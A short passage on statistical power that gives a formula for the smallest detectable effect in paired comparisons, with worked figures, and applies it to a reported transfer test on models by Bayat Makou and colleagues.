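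The study should also state the smallest effect it could reliably detect. For an average difference over *n* pairs, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × SD / √n

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. If it is 0.20, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.056 with 100 pairs and 0.028 with 400. With 100 pairs, a study would probably miss a true difference of 0.03. As with confidence, showing that a difference is small requires an equivalence test.

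Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029. The advantage disappeared when they replaced the removed activations with zeros, but that also reduced accuracy to near chance in the larger models, which left little room for a difference.
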